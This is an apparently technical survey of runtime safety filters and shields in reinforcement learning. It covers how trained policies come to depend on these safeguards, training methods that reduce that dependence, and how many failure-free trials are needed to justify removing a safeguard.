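The slight rise from 0.89 to 0.92 doesn't mean removing the filter helped. The filter intervened only once in those 1,000 runs, so it could have changed the outcome of at most one. The other 28 or more extra successes must come from chance differences between the two sets of runs, such as different starting positions. Paired runs would have removed most of this noise.

Success rates can also hide dangerous behaviour. In tests of another backup filter, agents trained without a penalty docked in 85% of runs with the filter on and 83% with it off, but with it off they broke the speed limits on about two thirds of all time steps. The test therefore has to record the failures the team defined in advance, as well as whether the system completed its task.

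Hamilton and colleagues found dependence more often with PPO than with SAC. The docking results are weak evidence for this difference, because the SAC agents rarely docked even with a filter, so their success rate could not fall much without one. But their violations often increased sharply. In one 2D set-up, the filter intervened 46 times per run, and without it the agents committed 357 violations per run.

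### Results from a game of Snake

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) found a similar result with a different kind of safeguard in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a snake through a maze of corridors. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by making the other snake crash into it. Before the agent's snake reaches a crossing, the shield calculates the risk of a collision for each way it could turn and blocks those that are too risky.

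The most telling experiment rewarded agents for cutting off their opponent, which meant getting dangerously close. One agent trained without a shield, one trained with a shield, and two trained with a shield and a penalty for every blocked move. Each then played 1,000 games without a shield. The agent trained without a shield won 870, and the agent trained with a shield but no penalty won 698. The penalties helped somewhat: the agent trained with a penalty and a strict shield won 776 games, and the one trained with a penalty and a permissive shield won 741.

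With the shield on, all four agents won between 906 and 925 games. The agent that had won only 698 games without the shield won 906 with it, just seven fewer than the agent trained without a shield. Testing only with the shield on would have hidden nearly all of the difference between these two agents. The training record was misleading, because the shielded agents earned more reward during training. Könighofer and colleagues also paused training every 10,000 steps to play 1,000 games without a shield. In these games, the agents trained with a shield generally collided more often, although a strict shield with penalties substantially reduced collisions for a more cautious type of agent. The researchers concluded that an agent trained with a shield also needs one in operation.

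The study reports only one agent for each training method. A thousand games are enough to show that the agent with 698 wins was worse alone than the one with 870, but not how much of the difference came from the training method rather than luck in training. The gap between 776 and 741 wins is small enough that another pair of agents might well reverse it.

More recent experiments by Gadipudi and colleagues (2026) also point to dependence, since their robots collided in nearly every episode without the filter. The size of the loss clearly varies with the task, but dependence occurs beyond small games and with more than one kind of filter.

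### Why each policy needs its own test

Hamilton and colleagues concluded that chance, through the random seed, decides whether an agent becomes dependent on the filter. The seed sets the network's starting values and the agent's early random actions, which affect what it experiences later. One spacecraft may learn to brake early, while another may learn to approach at full speed and let the filter slow it down. If the filter makes both dock safely and interventions carry no penalty, the reward does little to favor early braking.

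Averages can hide these differences. A success rate of 0.34 across ten agents could mean that three or four dock almost every time and the rest almost never do, or that all ten dock about a third of the time. Hamilton and colleagues report that only some agents became dependent, citing the larger standard deviations as evidence. This argument doesn't work for success rates, because any set of successes and failures that averages 0.34 has a standard deviation of 0.47, whichever agents produced them. Reporting each agent's result separately would have shown whether only some became dependent.

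The policy that will be deployed needs its own test without the safeguard, and so does any retrained version of it. Testing many seeds is a good way to judge a training method, but it doesn't show whether a particular policy depends on the safeguard. If a method produces dependent policies 30% of the time, a team that uses it once can't tell from the average over ten other policies whether it got one.

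Teams often train several policies and keep the best. This is sensible, but the chosen policy then needs a second test on fresh trials, because its good result may be partly luck. Suppose ten policies each fail in 1% of trials and a team tests each one 100 times. Each policy has a 37% chance of showing no failures, so there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten will show none, even though none is better than the others.

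Hamilton and colleagues ran each policy 100 times, which was enough to detect large losses but would reveal little about rarer failures. A policy that fails once in 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of completing 100 runs without failing. An on/off test of this size can therefore rule out severe dependence on the safeguard, but it can't establish that a policy meets a strict limit on failures.

### Testing without causing harm

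Switching off a safeguard exposes the system to the danger it was meant to prevent, so simulation is the obvious place to start. A simulated crash does no physical damage, and the simulator can repeat the same starting state and random events with and without the safeguard. Hamilton and colleagues end a pendulum run at the first violation, since continuing would test how well the agent swings the pendulum back up. However, a simulator can differ from the real system, and an unprotected policy may spend more time in the near-failure states where those differences matter most.

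Another harmless option is to let the policy propose actions while a person or an older system does the work. Testers can compare the proposals with the actions taken and look for dangerous ones. This shows how the policy responds to real situations, but only those that somebody else's actions led to. For example, a driving policy that would gradually drift out of its lane can't do so in this test, because the human driver keeps bringing the car back to the centre.

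Tests on real hardware can replace the safeguard with an outer one that acts much later. For example, a warehouse robot could run without its collision filter while a simple emergency stop cuts the power just before contact. Testers should count every emergency stop as a failure. This may overstate the failure rate slightly, but it keeps the outer safeguard from hiding the failures the test is meant to find. Testers can also replace people with dummies and hard obstacles with foam. Lowering the robot's speed is less helpful because it changes the operating conditions and gives the policy more time to correct its mistakes.

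Testers can run a language model on an isolated computer with copies of the files and accounts it normally uses. The classifier that normally stops dangerous answers can keep running with its blocking turned off, so that testers see both what the model does and what the classifier would have caught. Only the testers receive the answers, and the computer must have no connection through which the model could affect anyone outside the test.

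## Training a system to work without its safeguard

A test with the safeguard off can show that a policy depends on it, but removing the dependence requires changing how the policy learns. The policy becomes dependent because it never learns that its unsafe proposals are bad and never practises recovering from near-failure states. A training method that addresses only one of these problems can still produce a policy that crashes without the safeguard.

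### Why unsafe proposals look good in training

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call it action aliasing when a filter corrects several unsafe proposals to the same safe action, so that all of them earn the same reward. As an invented example, suppose a robot is 0.5 metres from a wall and its goal lies beside the wall. The filter limits the robot's speed towards the wall to twice the remaining distance per second, which is 1 metre per second here. The robot earns one point per centimetre of progress, and each time step lasts a twentieth of a second.

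| Proposed speed towards the wall | Speed with the filter on | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 2.5 |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 5 |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 5 |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 5 |

A policy that always proposes 2 metres per second is safe with the filter on, because the gap to the wall shrinks by a tenth at each step and never reaches zero. Without the filter, it moves 10 centimetres per step and hits the wall on the fifth step, after a quarter of a second.

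Many learning algorithms, including soft actor-critic (SAC), train two networks. The critic estimates the total future reward of each action, and the actor, or policy, learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. In the example, the critic learns to rate the three faster proposals equally. Those ratings are correct while the filter is on, but once it is off, the ratings of the unsafe proposals are far too high.

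Random exploration makes this worse. SAC tries random actions near its current best one. Suppose the noise adds or subtracts 0.5 metres per second with equal probability. A policy that aims for 1 metre per second will propose 0.5 half the time and average 3.75 points, while one that aims for 2 will always get 5. Training therefore favours proposals well beyond the safe limit, where noise doesn't lower the score.

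Engineers can treat the filter as part of the robot's surroundings or build it into the policy as a final layer. Markgraf and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable performance is the same either way. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was a final layer. With that design, the training program calculates how the outcome would change if the proposal changed slightly, and going from 1.5 to 1.6 metres per second changes nothing because the filter converts both proposals to the same action.

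The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. At 4 points per metre per second, the proposals of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 metres per second would earn 5, 3 and 1 points, so the policy gains by slowing down even slightly. With a fixed penalty of 2 points, they would earn 5, 3 and 3, so a policy proposing 2.0 would gain nothing by slowing to 1.5. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which proportional penalties often produced better policies than fixed penalties or none. But Hamilton and colleagues found in spacecraft docking experiments that a penalty can reduce dependence on the safeguard without eliminating it.

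### Why near-failure states are missing

A penalty teaches the policy only about states it visits. Gadipudi and colleagues proved that when each robot sets its own velocity directly, runs with and without the filter are identical until the policy proposes a velocity the filter would change. After that, the unfiltered robot may enter states that are missing from the policy's training data.

The problem is worse for a machine that controls its acceleration, because its current speed also matters. A drone that is close to an obstacle and flying fast towards it has to brake hard at once. Filtered flights rarely produce that combination of distance and speed, so the policy gets little training on it.

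An action mask avoids aliasing because the policy never proposes a blocked action, but this also prevents the policy from learning what those actions would do.

### Fading the safeguard out

Withdrawing the safeguard gradually during training is one way to supply the missing experience. Carr, Junges and colleagues tried this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) on six grid-world tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps or getting past patrolling robots. The agent could see only part of its surroundings, so the shield kept track of every state the agent might be in and masked any action that could be unsafe in one of them.

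After 1,000 episodes with the shield on, the researchers either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually to zero. Whenever the shield was off, the agent could take a forbidden action and receive the negative reward for it. The table gives the average number of violations over the six tasks, with 5,000 training episodes each.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
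|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |

Fading out the shield led to a hundredth as many violations after training as switching it off suddenly, but only the permanent shield prevented them all. The 27 violations during training would also be real accidents on hardware. The sudden switch-off was milder than removing a safeguard from a finished system that no longer learns, because these agents kept learning for thousands of episodes afterwards and could recover.

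### Adding safety to the reward

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, keep the filter on throughout training and add a safety term to the reward. The name refers to control barrier functions, mathematical measures of safety such as the gap $h$ between a robot and a wall. If the policy proposes velocity $v$ and the filter corrects it to $v^{\text{safe}}$, the added reward is

$$r = \min\left(\nabla h^{\top} v + \alpha h,\; 0\right) + \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v - v^{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1.$$

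The first part measures how far the proposal breaks the filter's rule. The second part falls from 0 towards $-1$ as the correction gets larger. In the wall example, with $\sigma$ at 0.5 metres per second, proposals of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 would receive 0, $-1.13$ and $-1.98$, so they can now be distinguished.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, in 1,000 random environments:

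| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, no filter | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When run without the filter, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than one trained with no protection. Most of the improvement in unfiltered success came from the safety reward. Adding the filter to that reward during training raised unfiltered success by 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance, although the gain was 4.1 points when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion. The filter's benefits were clearer during training, which it made safer and faster. Even for the best policy, switching the filter off raised the share of unsuccessful runs from 1.0% to 7.3%.

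Yang and colleagues also trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulation and ran it without a filter. It walked around obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed 30-centimetre steps that a policy trained without their method failed to climb. These demonstrations show that the approach can work on a complex machine, but they don't provide a failure rate.

### Alternating between the task and safety

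A penalty requires someone to choose how much safety counts against performance, and Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, prove that no finite weight is quite enough when the best safe action lies on the safety limit. At the limit, going slightly further would still improve performance, while a penalty on the squared distance beyond the limit starts from zero with zero slope. Training therefore settles a little outside, at a distance of

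$$\frac{\lVert \nabla \ell \rVert}{\lambda},$$

where $\nabla \ell$ is the remaining pull towards better performance and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. A larger weight brings the policy closer to the limit but forces training to take smaller steps.

Cao and Borrelli instead alternate between the two aims. Their policy learns by imitating an expert controller. After each imitation step, the training program takes up to eight safety steps, which move the policy's actions towards the nearest ones that the filter would accept. They tested the resulting policies, without a filter, on a simulated racing car. They counted a run as a violation if the car left the track or turned more than 90 degrees from the track's direction.

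| Training method | Runs with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Imitating the expert with its filter on | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Adding a penalty, at its best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Alternating imitation and safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The expert had no violations with its filter on, but a policy that imitated only this safe driving still failed in one run in fifteen. Small copying errors can take a car to places the expert never visited.

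Cao and Borrelli also prove that, under certain conditions, their method converges to safe actions on the training states. Those conditions did not hold in the racing task. The filter intervened in only 6 to 7.5% of the states used for the safety steps, and most of each correction affected states that needed none. The improvement came from the training data instead. The car's driving determined which states entered the data, and the expert supplied an action for each. When the researchers trained new policies by plain imitation on data from a run with safety steps, 3.6% of the test runs had violations, compared with 30.6% for data from a run without them. This fits the idea that missing states cause much of the dependence. Because the guarantee covers only the training states, Cao and Borrelli call a runtime filter "a sensible fallback".

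### Copying the filter into the policy

Gadipudi and colleagues address both causes. To avoid aliasing, they replace SAC with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an algorithm that learns only from actions in the training record. The critic rates the safe action the robot executed, not the raw proposal, and the policy learns to imitate executed actions that turned out better than expected. In the wall example, if the policy proposed 2 metres per second, the record would show the executed speed of 1, and the policy would learn to choose 1.

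The researchers generate the missing states. Each training update uses 256 states, and in 40% of them robots are within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or each other and heading towards it. The rest are recorded states, half of them slightly altered. In a method called filter distillation, a simple controller proposes a movement towards the goal, the filter corrects it, and the policy learns to output the corrected movement. No robot carries out these movements, so training remains free of collisions.

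The researchers then removed one component at a time to see which mattered. They trained every policy in the table with three robots and four obstacles and ran it without a filter. Each figure comes from three training runs, with 100 test episodes per run.

| Training method | Episodes with a collision: 3 robots, 4 obstacles | Episodes with a collision: 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
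| IQL | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC and distillation | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| IQL and distillation (the full method) | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Distillation only | 0.0% | 2.0% |

Learning from executed actions removed most collisions in three-robot teams, but it didn't help in a crowd that the training data didn't cover. Distillation mattered more, since every policy that used it avoided collisions in three-robot teams. The advantage of IQL over SAC in larger teams is less certain, because changing only the sensing radius used in training made a bigger difference than switching algorithms. With sixteen robots, the full method's collision rate ranged from 7.0% to 15.7% depending on that radius.

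The researchers also varied how strongly training favours imitating the filter. With three robots, there were no collisions at any setting. With sixteen, the collision rate was 36.0% at the weakest setting and 1.3% at the strongest. A team that tested only under the training conditions could not have told these policies apart.

Across all the training conditions, policies that sensed only nearby robots and obstacles had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. Policies that saw the whole arena collided in 7 to 8% of episodes in the hardest setting, because they cut through narrow gaps where the policies with local sensing waited. The next section explains how low a failure rate 1,800 episodes without a collision can establish.

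### From training loss to collision probability

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a series of bounds linking the training loss to the probability of a collision. The distillation loss measures the average squared difference between the policy's actions and the filter's. The filter's actions obey its rule, so an action close to one of them can break the rule only slightly. Let $\nu_c$ be the amount by which the policy closes gap $c$ faster than the rule allows. If the policy's action is within 0.1 metres per second of the filter's, $\nu_c$ is at most 0.1 for an obstacle and 0.14 for a pair of robots.

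The next link turns this excess speed into distance. If $h_c$ is the gap and $\Delta t$ the length of a time step, then

$$h_c(t+1) \ge (1-\alpha\Delta t)\,h_c(t) - \Delta t\,\nu_c(t).$$

With the researchers' settings, $\alpha\Delta t$ is 0.15, so the effect of each error fades by 15% per step instead of accumulating. A gap of zero still leaves a safety margin $\rho_c$, and the robot collides only if it uses up the whole margin. This can't happen if $\nu_c$ always stays below $\alpha\rho_c$, which is 0.225 metres per second for obstacles.

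A real policy will sometimes exceed this limit, so the last link gives a probability. At any given time step,

$$\Pr(\text{collision on } c) \le \frac{C\,\mathbb{E}[\nu_c^2]}{(\alpha\rho_c)^2},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[\nu_c^2]$ is the average squared excess over the states used for distillation. The constant $C$ expresses the coverage assumption, which is that the unfiltered policy visits no kind of state more than $C$ times as often as distillation samples it. If the policy reaches states that distillation never samples, no finite $C$ exists and the bound says nothing.

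The proof needs only a weaker version of this assumption, which the researchers could measure. In the training conditions, $C$ was at most 0.83 for obstacles and walls and up to 8 for pairs of robots. But they had to run the policy without its filter to measure $C$. The training loss alone is therefore not enough to certify a policy, and a value of $C$ measured with three robots may not hold for sixteen.

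The bound is also too loose to meet a strict limit. For policies trained with five robots and four obstacles, the typical excess was about 0.05 metres per second. With $C$ at 0.83, a rough calculation gives a collision probability of up to 4% per step for one obstacle. An episode can last 1,000 steps, so the bound per episode exceeds 100%, although these policies collided in 0.7% of episodes. Lowering the bound to 1% per episode would require an excess about 60 times smaller.

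The chain is more useful for comparing policies. Gadipudi and colleagues checked it on 75 policies, and every link held. Among the 21 that controlled velocity directly, those with a higher distillation loss generally collided more often (rank correlation 0.86). The guarantee is weaker still for policies that control acceleration, because the time between control steps can use up nearly the whole margin. The researchers therefore rely on tests for those policies, including all the ones they flew on real drones.

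### Larger teams, real drones and a rebuilt rival

The three-robot policies worked fairly well in larger teams, with no collisions in teams of up to eight robots. In random layouts, collisions occurred in less than 1% of episodes for teams of up to sixteen and in 3.3% for teams of twenty. When all the robots started on a circle and had to cross its centre, collisions occurred only in teams of more than twelve.

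The researchers then flew three or five small Crazyflie quadrotors at a time without a filter. A motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions, and a computer on the ground ran the policy. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other flight, the only one with the obstacles in a tight row, two drones met in the central opening and the policy steered them into each other. The drones had followed their commands accurately, so the policy was at fault. The same training method had produced no collisions in 300 simulated episodes with three drones and four obstacles, but the policy failed when the obstacles were arranged in an unfamiliar way.

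Gadipudi and colleagues compared their method with CBF-RL, which led to collisions in 23 to 67% of episodes when several robots controlled their acceleration. This is weak evidence about the original CBF-RL, because Yang and colleagues trained single robots with PPO, while Gadipudi and colleagues rebuilt the method on a multi-robot version of SAC, which had failed badly in their own tests. They also tried only three weights for the safety reward, with one training run each, and the largest worked best.

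The rebuilt version also performed poorly with its filter on. With three robots and four obstacles, it reached at most 13% of its goals, because its reward penalized approaching any obstacle and every route through the crossing passed near one. With a single robot that set its own velocity, it did as well as the new method. The comparison therefore shows that the rebuilt version handled crowds badly, but not that the original would or that removing the filter caused the failures. The tests that removed one component at a time are better evidence for distillation, because they compared policies in the same software with the same filter.

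### The case for keeping the filter

All these methods aim to make a policy safe on its own, but none has matched a good filter that stays on. The alternative is to train the policy with a filter and never remove it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* gives the strongest theoretical support for this approach by proving that a perfect filter need not reduce performance in the long run. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could lead to a state from which no policy can guarantee safety.

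Every policy is safe when run through the filter, and the filter leaves every safe policy unchanged. The best policy with the filter therefore earns as much reward as the best safe policy. If an algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward when training with the filter, the policy and filter together come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward any safe system could earn. The policy needs no safety penalty or information about the filter.

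The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every run starts in a safe state, that the environment's rules don't change, that rewards are bounded and that the learning algorithm converges. It doesn't establish how long convergence takes. Real filters are imperfect. In the paper's experiments with a simulated car, one filter simulated each proposed action to check that the car could still stop safely afterwards, and allowed no violations in any training run. Another filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some.

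*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the argument to contests between two players. It proves that with perfect filters, neither player can gain by switching to another safe policy if training has found an equilibrium and the opponent also plays safely. In the experiments, two four-legged robots each tried to cross the other's line, and a robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Policies trained and tested with the same filter won 76.5% of their games, while the best rival method won 56.0%.

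Adding the filter afterwards to policies trained without it reduced their safety violations, but their win rates changed by at most 7.4 percentage points and stayed far below 76.5%. These policies kept proposing unsafe moves, and the constant corrections disrupted their play. Adding or removing a safeguard after training can therefore hurt, which is a good argument for using the same one throughout. However, the filter was imperfect, and the robots trained with it still violated a safety rule in 10% of simulated games. Against a human opponent, they did so in two of ten rounds when attacking and one of ten when defending.

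*FAITH* (2026) follows the same plan with a learned filter, and notes that its mathematical result does not guarantee that the deployed system is safe, because the learned filter only approximates the ideal one. Developers who keep a filter permanently therefore have to verify the filter instead of the policy. This is often worthwhile because, as Hobbs and colleagues noted, a filter is usually simpler to verify.

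The theorem about performance also leaves out the computation and communication a filter uses, and saving these is the main argument for the unfiltered robots. In the hardest training setting, Gadipudi and colleagues' policies reached 93 to 95% of their goals without the filter, and the filter itself reached 95%, so removing it saved those resources but didn't improve performance.

A team has to choose between these approaches before training, because the theorem covers only the policy and filter together, and the policy may still propose unsafe actions. A policy trained to work without the filter can still be used with it. Yang and colleagues trained a policy this way, and it succeeded in 99.0% of environments when they left the filter on, slightly more than the policy trained with only the filter.

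## Counting the failure-free trials needed

A team that tests a policy without its safeguard and sees no failure needs to know which failure rates the result rules out. Suppose the policy fails in each trial with probability $p$, whatever happened in the other trials. It gets through $n$ trials without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a policy failing exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time:

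$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Rearranging it gives an upper bound on $p$ of about $3/n$ after $n$ failure-free trials, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The last column of the table assumes one trial a minute, a little longer than the longest of the robot episodes described earlier.

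| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free trials, 95% confidence | Failure-free trials, 99% confidence | Time for the 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 7 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 5.7 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 57 years |
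| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 570 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 5,700 years |

For a system that runs continuously and fails at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of running $T$ hours without failure is $e^{-\lambda T}$, so a failure-free test must last about $3/\lambda$ hours for 95% confidence. Such tests are practical for modest limits. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Bishop, 2020) quotes Martyn Thomas's estimate that it takes about 200 days to show, with 99% confidence, that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 hours. Bishop adds that the British nuclear industry uses statistical testing for safety-critical systems.

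### When failures occur

A failure during the test doesn't make the data useless, but it does raise the bound. With $k$ failures in $n$ trials, the exact upper bound is the rate $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

For small rates, the solution is a constant divided by $n$:

| Failures observed | Bound at 95% confidence | Bound at 99% confidence |
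|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 4.6/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 6.6/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 8.4/n |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 10.0/n |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 20.1/n |

One failure in 2,995 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. To get back to 1 in 1,000, the team would need about 4,740 trials in total with no second failure. The team has to plan for this extension before the test starts, because a second chance also makes an unsafe system more likely to pass. If the team decides to extend only after seeing the failure, a system that fails exactly 1 in 1,000 times will pass 7.6% of the time rather than 5%.

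### Good systems that fail the test

A system that meets the limit is still unlikely to pass the zero-failure test unless its failure rate is well below the limit. If the limit is $L$ and the test has $3/L$ trials, a system that fails half as often as the limit allows will fail 1.5 times on average during the test. Its chance of passing is $e^{-1.5}$, or about 22%. A system with a failure rate one-tenth of the limit has about a 74% chance. For a 95% chance, the failure rate would have to be about 58 times lower than the limit.

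A longer test that tolerates a few failures is fairer. These are the figures for a limit of 1 in 1,000, with a test that a system exactly at the limit would pass 5% of the time:

| Failures allowed | Trials | System at half the limit passes | System at a tenth of the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% | over 99.9% |

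Failing a zero-failure test is thus only weak evidence that a policy is bad, but the team still lacks the evidence it wanted for removing the safeguard. Allowing ten failures makes sense in simulation, where failures harm no one. If each failure could injure someone, the team may have to accept that a zero-failure test will often reject a good policy.

### What 1,800 collision-free episodes establish

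Gadipudi and colleagues tested 18 separately trained policies without a filter, each for 100 simulated episodes, and the robots had no collisions. The policies covered three combinations of robots and obstacles and two ways of controlling the robots, with three training runs for each. Because each policy ran for only 100 episodes, the upper bound on its collision rate is $3/100$, or about 3% per episode. If one policy had completed all 1,800 episodes without a collision, its bound would be $3/1{,}800$, or about 0.17%.

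The pooled figure of 0.17% is still a valid bound on the average collision rate of these 18 policies, but one policy could be much worse than the average. If 17 of them never collided and the last collided in 3% of episodes, the average would be 0.17%, and there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in the whole test.

A third of the episodes contained only one robot, which could hit an obstacle or a wall but not another robot. Each combination of robots, obstacles and control method had 300 episodes, enough for an upper bound of about 1% on the average failure rate of its three policies.

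Someone who wants to use the training method again needs to know how often it produces a bad policy, and for that there are only 18 trials, one per policy. Even if 100 episodes were certain to expose a bad policy, up to 15% of the method's policies could be bad. The robots' record is good evidence that the method removes severe dependence on the filter. But showing that a particular policy collides in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes would take 2,995 collision-free episodes from that policy alone.

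### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation limits catastrophic failures to one in a billion hours. At that limit, the zero-failure test takes 3 billion hours. One copy of the system would have to run continuously for about 342,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years.

NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made the best-known case against such tests in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used an even stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

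A test can also be designed to limit both kinds of error, with a 5% chance of rejecting a system that meets the requirement and about a 1% chance of accepting one that fails ten times as often. Such a test runs until the third failure, which would take an average of 342 years with 10,000 copies of the system.

The electronics standard IEC 61508 turns the same arithmetic into a table for software that already has a record of use. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the table, which is in Annex D of the standard's seventh part. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give a version of their own. Both are for failure-free hours at 95% confidence:

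| Safety integrity level | Permitted failures per hour | Hours in Annex D | Hours in Ladkin and Littlewood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (strictest) | 1 in 100 million | 3 billion | 300 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 300 million | 30 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 30 million | 3 million |
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 million | 300,000 |

The two figures differ by a factor of ten because each level covers a range of failure rates. Annex D uses the lowest rate in the range, while Ladkin and Littlewood use the highest, which is all a system must meet to qualify for the level. They call Annex D "sparse and sometimes misleading" and object mainly that it encourages developers to look up a number of hours without checking whether the statistics apply to their software.

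### Attempts to shorten the test

Running trials faster than real time greatly shortens testing for some systems. Butler and Finelli considered a test that takes a tenth of a second per input. They calculated that testing to their requirement would take 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second in use, but 16 months for one that receives a single input a day. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, reports running 320 tests a second on each processor core for a control program. At that speed, a 32-core computer would take under eight minutes to run the 4.6 million failure-free tests needed to show, with 99% confidence, a failure rate below one in a million.

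The saving depends on what counts as a trial. A program that answers separate requests can process a million quickly. A flight-control system uses ten or more inputs a second, so each hour of flight contains at least 36,000, and the system's own actions influence the sequence. Ashmore considers millions of hours of testing barely plausible. Faster simulation can shorten the testing, but then the result depends on the simulator.

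A team that keeps its safeguard could also test the policy and the safeguard separately and multiply their failure rates. If the limit is one failure in 100 million tasks, the team might try to show that the policy fails in at most one task in 10,000 and that the safeguard misses at most one in 10,000 of those failures. Each claim takes only about 30,000 trials without a failure or a miss. But the safeguard has to be tested on the policy's own failures, and a policy that fails once in 10,000 tasks needs 300 million tasks to produce 30,000 of them, which is as many as testing the whole system directly would take.

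Using artificial dangerous cases would be much quicker, but it requires assuming that the safeguard catches real failures equally well. Butler and Finelli found the same obstacle in systems that run several versions of a program and take a vote. If three versions fail independently, each once in 10,000 hours, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. Even if two actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably show no joint failure. In an experiment they describe, 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

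Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different argument and considered what engineers could do instead. Aviation relies on strict development rules rather than a measured failure rate for software, and this approach has a good record. *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, puts the failure rate of critical computers on aircraft such as the Airbus A320 at about one in 100 million hours, based on hundreds of millions of hours in service. Daniels and Tudor add that software developed to these rules has never caused the loss of an airliner in passenger service by failing to implement its requirements. This record is weak evidence for the safety of a trained policy, because nobody writes the policy line by line from a list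 of requirements.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that no single piece of software needs such a low failure rate. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, no one could assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protection. A runtime safeguard is this kind of protection. If removing it requires a failure rate far lower than any feasible test can confirm, a clean test record can't justify the removal.

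### What prior evidence adds

The zero-failure test does not use anything known about the policy before the test. A Bayesian analysis expresses that knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then updates the prior with the test results.

The simplest prior treats all failure rates as equally plausible. Littlewood and Strigini showed that after $t_0$ failure-free hours, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is then

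$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of surviving the next 100 hours is 91%, and the next 10,000, 9%. The rule for separate trials is nearly the same, so 1,800 clean episodes from a single policy would give about even odds of 1,800 more. These odds are consistent with the policy's upper bound of 0.17%, because at that rate it would collide three times on average in another 1,800 episodes.

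A more favourable prior can shorten the test, but it has to be very favourable. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone must already believe to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, the person had to believe before the test that the chance was 46%. The test raised this to 50%, so nearly all the final confidence came from the prior.

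A prior can come from the record of the method that produced the system. If $n$ earlier products all met the requirement and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will too at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. If 18 earlier policies all met it, the chance is 95%. This assumes that the new policy resembles the old ones and that all 18 are known to have met the requirement. Establishing that for a strict requirement takes a long test of each policy.

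### Conservative Bayesian inference

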